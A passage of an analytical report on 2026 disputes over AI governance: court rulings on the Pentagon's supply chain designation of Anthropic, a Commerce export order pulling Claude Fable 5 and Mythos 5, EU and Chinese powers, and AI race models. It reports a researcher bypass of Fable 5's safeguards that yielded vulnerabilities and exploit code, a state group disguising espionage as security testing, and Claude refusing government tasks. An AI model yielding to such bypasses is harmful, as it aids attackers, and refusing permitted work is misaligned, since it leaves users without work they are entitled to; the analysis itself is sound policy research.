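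The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This argument has some merit, because in his ultimatum of 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the "all lawful uses" clause, but did not ask the company to stop talking. But Lin pointed out that the department had worked under the usage limits for two years, and that its records did not mention a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She also found it telling that Michael had emailed Anthropic about a nearly finished deal two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat.

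Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work for refusing the clause, even if it had said nothing in public. But anger at the company's public criticism is a better explanation than the refusal for why a housing agency had to stop using Claude and why a contractor could not use it in civilian work.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Although a company has no right to a government contract, it has a right to be considered for one. Because the government had taken that right away while publicly branding Anthropic an adversary, it owed the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Lin relied on a ruling that the Washington appeals court had made nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. With notice, Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's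 mistake about access.

Lin held that § 3252 is directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He had to decide whether something less drastic would work and explain this to Congress, but he didn't discuss any alternative in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

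Anthropic argued that the president had no constitutional authority to order every agency to stop using a company's products, but Lin found that it had not shown this. She blocked the order because it was retaliation and because Anthropic had received no hearing. A president who gave a different reason and let the company respond first might be able to issue much the same order.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to Lin's ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason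 for calling the supplier a potential saboteur.

### The appeals court's ruling

In April, three judges in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reasoning. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

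On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. The main dispute was over the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that a designation requires a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. The wording gives this some support, because the phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage.

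The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean "arrange, operate, or control". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that restricts its product for good reasons can be as much of a supply chain risk as one that does so for a foreign government.

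The majority then had to find a way Anthropic could control a model already running on Pentagon systems. The government had dropped its claim that the company could access a deployed copy. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also relied on cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

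Katsas wrote that Anthropic had both the will and the ability to use training to enforce its contractual limits, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes this passage. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

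Katsas was right to concentrate on training, since it was the only one of Anthropic's controls that could have stopped Claude Gov mid-task. However, the evidence that Anthropic would use it this way seems thin. The refusals in Lin's ruling came from an ordinary commercial model at a public health agency, and Claude Gov was trained differently. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it, so it would know before battle about any refusal that appeared in testing. The majority's best answer is that § 4713 is about risk, so the Pentagon need not wait for a failure, and that no test can cover everything that might happen in a war.

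The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It found no denial of due process, since the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to contest them. It considered any missing steps harmless because a hearing beforehand "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". Lin had taken almost the opposite position on the designation she reviewed, refusing to assume that better information could have made no difference.

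Henderson dissented because she thought the government, and now the court, had read the law too broadly. In her view, Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She did not think Congress had intended the choice a contractor would now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

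Her view is compatible with the words "any person". They plainly include American companies, but they only determine who can be a risk, and the disagreement is about which acts count. A law can cover an American saboteur without covering an American company that announces its restrictions in advance. The majority's reading has no obvious limit, because every software company "arranges" and "controls" what its product does, and most products have some restriction that a customer might dislike.

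### How both rulings can stand

Lin did not rule on the § 4713 designation, and the Washington court did not rule on the president's order, the contractor ban or the § 3252 designation. Neither court has authority over the other. After losing in California, the government relied on the separation between the cases, telling the Washington court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

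The readings of the statutes are fairly easy to reconcile. An open refusal could be a way of "manipulating" a product under § 4713 without being the act of an "adversary" under § 3252. The rulings on speech are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, but Lin concluded that he was punishing Anthropic's criticism, while the Washington court concluded that he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. The difference may be partly because Lin was also reviewing the much wider government and contractor bans. But she found the § 3252 designation retaliatory as well, and it did roughly the same thing as the designation that the Washington court upheld.

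Anthropic's defeat in Washington undoes much of what it won in California. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may deal with Anthropic in work unrelated to the Pentagon. But the company is still barred from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

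The California case could also change again. The government has appealed an earlier, temporary version of Lin's injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also claimed that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress requires, and that the majority had departed from the court's own decisions on due process and ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

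Outside groups have mostly supported Anthropic. Before the September ruling, the court received fifteen briefs supporting the company, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from 149 former judges. One brief, from Thayer, supported the government. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling on behalf of computer and communications companies, which had backed Anthropic earlier. On 20 October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full court to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

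The number of briefs suggests that companies with no stake in Anthropic's two limits expect the ruling to affect them. But the number of briefs doesn't settle a legal question, and many of these groups have their own reasons to want a narrow law.

On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to accept if the majority's reading covers any supplier that can control its own product. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court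 had not announced a decision when he wrote. The designation remains in force until the court acts.

### What a developer can expect if it builds in limits

A developer that wants to restrict military use can write the restriction into its contract or train it into the model. Training is normally the stronger choice, but the September ruling makes it legally riskier. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because the company was able to train Claude and willing to enforce its terms through that training.

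Keeping the limits in the contract might not protect a developer. Anthropic's two limits were in its contract, and it still lost because the majority thought the company could put the same limits into a later model. A developer might reduce this risk by promising in writing not to train a disputed limit into anything it delivers. It could also give the department a list of known refusals to test before deployment. Neither step would guarantee protection, because the law allows the Secretary to act on a prediction.

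OpenAI's position also looks less secure than its contract suggests. OpenAI says it runs classifiers for the Pentagon, and these can stop a task more directly than a contract clause can. If control over what a product does is enough for a designation, OpenAI could be designated. Its main protection is that the department agreed to the arrangement, and a later Secretary could object to it.

A developer can still refuse, because a designation under § 4713 takes away defence business but does not oblige the company to change its model or give the Pentagon a copy. A company that sells little to the military or its contractors may be able to bear the loss. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including those Lin struck down, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

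The ruling may also discourage developers from being frank with the Pentagon. Anthropic stated its two limits openly, and the majority used Anthropic's firmness about them as evidence that the company might enforce them through training. If a developer said nothing about its model's trained refusals, the Pentagon would have less reason to designate it but would be more likely to discover those refusals during an operation.

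## Can a government withdraw or ration a model already on sale?

In June 2026 the US government took two commercial AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market in one evening, without a court order or a published rule. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter under export control law, which requires a government licence before foreign persons receive certain goods, software or access. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. The department withdrew the letter 18 days after sending it.

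Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites an Anthropic official who said the government had also approved the release.

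### From the letter to the restart

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The following Monday, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting some users from the licence requirement on Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* quotes the exemption, which covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the original letter on 30 June, and the public could use the model again the next day.

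The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using the model, because it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

### Why a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters normally concern particular buyers, such as a Chinese factory with suspected links to a weapons programme, but the letter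 to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

It also covered foreigners inside the United States, because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that this could keep the model from the researchers needed to fix it.

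In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows at best a user's rough location, not their citizenship. Many requests also come from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* gives the examples of internal tools and autonomous agents that pass prompts to the model. If a hospital in Ohio builds Fable 5 into its records system, Anthropic can see the hospital's account but not the nationality of the nurse using it.

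Americans therefore lost access too. Froman, president of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, joked in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that he had no choice but to write it without Fable 5's help.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order probably targeted foreigners because export law was the only legal tool immediately available, not because the government wanted to cut off Europe. This seems plausible, since a government worried about hacking would have little reason to trust all Americans and distrust all Europeans. But if developers respond by collecting proof of nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers. The government might find such an order easier to issue because fewer voters would complain.

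### The reported bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The government considered this a serious problem. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort when the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official likewise said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

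Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

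If these tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. A Chinese intelligence officer who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the identification of vulnerabilities, and its 30 June account added the exploit code. The government did not publish the Amazon report or any tests of its own, so outsiders could not settle the question.

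The two sides may also have been asking different questions. Anthropic asked what the bypass had produced, while a cautious official might have asked what else it could produce, since even a harmless result shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had got into this margin without reaching dangerous capabilities. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour.

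### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so customers got a slightly worse product. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong".

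If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why their failure in one case justified a worldwide shutdown. Perhaps the department learned how strong they were only from the tests, or perhaps it wanted more than a new classifier. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments. Anthropic published its own list the same day, promising the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, rapid warnings of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

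Lutnick's public explanation was brief. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. He did not publish the evaluation, so another developer can't tell from the episode how serious a bypass must be before the government acts, or what it would have to do to get its model back.

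Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of a bypass. It would score how much more the bypass lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily an attacker could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale would guide the companies' responses but would not bind the government.

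### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person in every country. Concern about military intelligence services in certain countries doesn't obviously justify restricting people who have no connection to them.

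A larger doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude, since the user receives a reply but not the weights. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of access. The bill suggests that the department does not already have that power.

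Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department could argue that access to a model is as good as a copy, because a rival can use it for distillation. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An expert can sometimes recover the source code from object code, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, access to a model would not be an export merely because someone could copy the model through its answers. The analogy is persuasive but would weaken if such copying became cheap and accurate.

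Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks its legal basis was at least plausible. He separates three things it might control. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only people who can obtain them, such as Anthropic's staff. Individual answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify, since most people who use Claude aren't seeking that kind of information. To justify one, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

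No court ruled on any of this. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion dropped the case after the order ended, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

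Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's supply chain designations, but this time it negotiated. A spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the situation. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than 18 days. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. A challenger would therefore have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it had misjudged the evidence.

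### Was the order justified?

The government had reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group passed the operation off as defensive security testing and delegated an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the model. Fable 5 was more capable than that model, and a trusted company had just reported a way past its safeguards, so an attack could have come before the government had conclusive proof.

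Anthropic also accepts that governments should have this kind of power. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and for a government power to block models that the testers found unacceptably risky. The company objected that the order came without a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

Many critics thought the order did little for security. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government will now switch off a model each time someone reports one. CEPA, a transatlantic-relations think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks. Its *Mythos danger false alarm* adds that the order did nothing to fix the exploitable flaws in much commercial software. A hospital that was using Fable 5 to find holes in its own systems would have lost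 its tool for finding those that remained.

The order also made the United States look like an unreliable supplier. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that these customers had no contractual remedy. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, notes that the administration had been trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the policy's volatility undercuts governance worldwide. The damage depends partly on how often the government issues such orders. Customers might forgive one 18-day interruption, but a bank in Frankfurt would now be foolish to rely on a single American model for anything essential.

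Some critics also doubt that export controls can stop rivals from catching up. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States can't use them to prevent frontier AI from spreading and would do better to regulate it at home. Reinsch, in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, compares the contest to a marathon and prefers running faster to tripping the other runner. These arguments are good against permanent controls but weaker against an emergency order, which might only need to keep a dangerous tool from an attacker until someone fixes it.

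The order's motive also drew suspicion. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of spite, and he lifted the order fairly quickly. But because the letter was secret and the government had published no standard for such orders, the public could not tell whether the reason was security or a grudge.

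A pause of a few days to check a worrying report from a credible source seems defensible. The remaining two weeks are harder to defend without evidence that Fable 5 could do something dangerous that freely available models could not.

### Review before release and approval of customers

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to promise a gentler approach. The order, reproduced in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review system. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer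 and the government choose together. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. But this provision doesn't limit powers under other laws, and export law already allowed the Commerce Department to demand licences. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court and sets out no appeal against the NSA director's decision. A developer may still decline to take part, but after 12 June any company considering this had to wonder whether it would receive a letter as a result.

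The government soon had a say in who could use the best models from more than one company. The annex to Lutnick's second letter was in effect a list of approved customers for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown reports that on the same day, another developer announced that it would first release its next generation of models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer said it had told the government about the partners' participation, and described the restriction as a short-term step.

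Mayer Brown doesn't say whether officials could reject customers on the second developer's list or only see who they were. Even without a formal veto, a company that had just watched a rival lose two models would probably not insist on serving a customer the government disliked. When Anthropic announced that the controls had ended, it said it was still coordinating with the government over which Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5. Informal approval of customers can therefore continue after the legal requirement ends, and it leaves a rejected customer with no formal decision to challenge.

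### The European Union and China

The European Union and China can also restrict a model that is already on sale, but they use different procedures.

| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | With what appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export order | Commerce Department | Its own assessment, which it can keep secret | Limited court review, mainly of whether it exceeded its powers |
| US review before release | Director of the NSA | Classified tests | None in the order, but taking part is voluntary |
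| EU AI Act | European Commission | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluation | The EU's courts |
| China's rules on generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies | The developer's security assessment and official inspections | Administrative review and the courts, in principle |

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and talk to the developer about remedies. Under Article 93 it may ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model. A developer that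 refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The standard of evidence is less clear. Article 93 requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it requires only that a request for withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would also expect the withdrawal to be proportionate.

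If the Amazon report had gone to Brussels instead, the Commission would probably have asked Anthropic for its test results. These would have included the finding that weaker models could do the same things, which would have made a withdrawal hard to justify. But the process might have taken weeks, and if the bypass had really been dangerous, attackers could have used it throughout. An EU restriction would also have been easier to obey because it applies to a market, and Anthropic can tell roughly where customers are much more easily than it can tell their nationality.

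China exercises much of its control before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data. If the company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, they can order it to suspend the service. The company can seek an administrative review or go to court, but it has good reason not to if it needs the same regulator's cooperation for its next product.

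These measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to control what Chinese companies supply abroad. On 7 July, a week after Lutnick lifted his order, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a conflict between China's worry about hacking and its strategy of spreading open models worldwide. Nine days after the Reuters report, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. An export control on such a model would have to take effect before the weights were published.

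## Do customers and rivals wear down a developer's own limits?

A developer loses sales by limiting its model when customers can get the same help elsewhere without the limit. Suppose a security firm uses a model to look for holes in its clients' software, and the developer's classifier blocks one request in twenty because it looks like an attack. The firm may put up with this while the model is clearly the best. If a rival then offers a model that is about as good but blocks only one request in a hundred, the firm will probably switch, and the developer will want to loosen its classifier.

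Investors also put pressure on a developer's limits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its new shareholders expect revenue to grow, and a finished model that the company keeps off the market brings in very little.

A rival's release can also remove the benefit of withholding a model. If a developer withholds a model that finds software flaws, criminals can't use it. Once another company publishes a model that finds the same flaws, criminals can use that instead, and the first developer is still losing sales.

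### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

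The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to zero, skipping precautions is almost the only way to win.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

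In an example with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Each win is worth 0.9, so the team gains about 0.009. It also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because each team gains more than it loses, both keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and each team still wins half the time, as it would if both had kept complete safety.

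In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more. Having more teams (a higher n) makes the race more dangerous because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by cutting its safety. Less enmity (a lower e) makes the race safer because losing to a rival matters less.

The safety level a team chooses depends on what it knows about its rivals. In the two-team example, if each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, so weaker teams take more risk. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.2, and with e = 1 it would rather take that small chance of success than let the leader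 win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the other team can't get ahead even with no precautions.

With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

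Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Extra teams add to the danger except when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

### Where the model fits badly

The model has no customers, so its teams earn nothing until one of them wins. AI companies sell a series of products, and a company in second place can earn billions. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds this income. In each round of its race, the teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips precautions may lose that round's sales if users find out. Suppose one of two teams skips them and works 50 per cent faster, which gives it 60 per cent of the market. If users find out a quarter of the time, and the other team then gets all the sales, the first team's expected share falls to 45 per cent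 and the careful team's rises to 55 per cent. Precautions still slow the careful team down, but the team that skips them no longer wins automatically.

Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that every precaution slows a team down. Some do, such as months of testing before release. But businesses will pay more for an AI model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't leak their secrets, so some safety work helps a company compete. And "safety" in their model means the chance of avoiding a disaster, which has little to do with a usage limit like Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. That kind of limit drives away customers but doesn't slow the company's research.

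The teams in the 2013 model also race only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research raises the level of capability that is safe. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further above that level. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so a firm may hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Faster safety research and more patient firms make holding back easier, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

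*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) assigns payoffs to a similar choice. Two firms that always play safe can expect 59 points each, while a firm that plays unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6 if it avoids disaster. The safe pair is therefore stable only if unsafe play carries at least a 51.5 per cent chance of losing everything. Two unsafe firms are also stable at any risk up to about 92 per cent. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but as the title indicates, the experiment links unsafe choices to falling behind, which suggests that a developer's limits are most at risk when it is behind its rivals.

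The newer work also differs from the 2013 model on the effects of firms knowing about each other's capabilities. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews several of these models, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. A firm in a single race has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but when the race continues, a firm that is holding back needs to see that its rival is doing the same.

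### Limits that companies loosened

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the clearest case of a company giving up a limit under competition. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old version required safeguards for each dangerous level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if they were not in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstripped its safety procedures.

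Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had shifted towards promoting growth and competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had written that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

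The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted. This is close to the race model's prediction. A developer that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping, and the world may be hardly any safer if its rivals carry on.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

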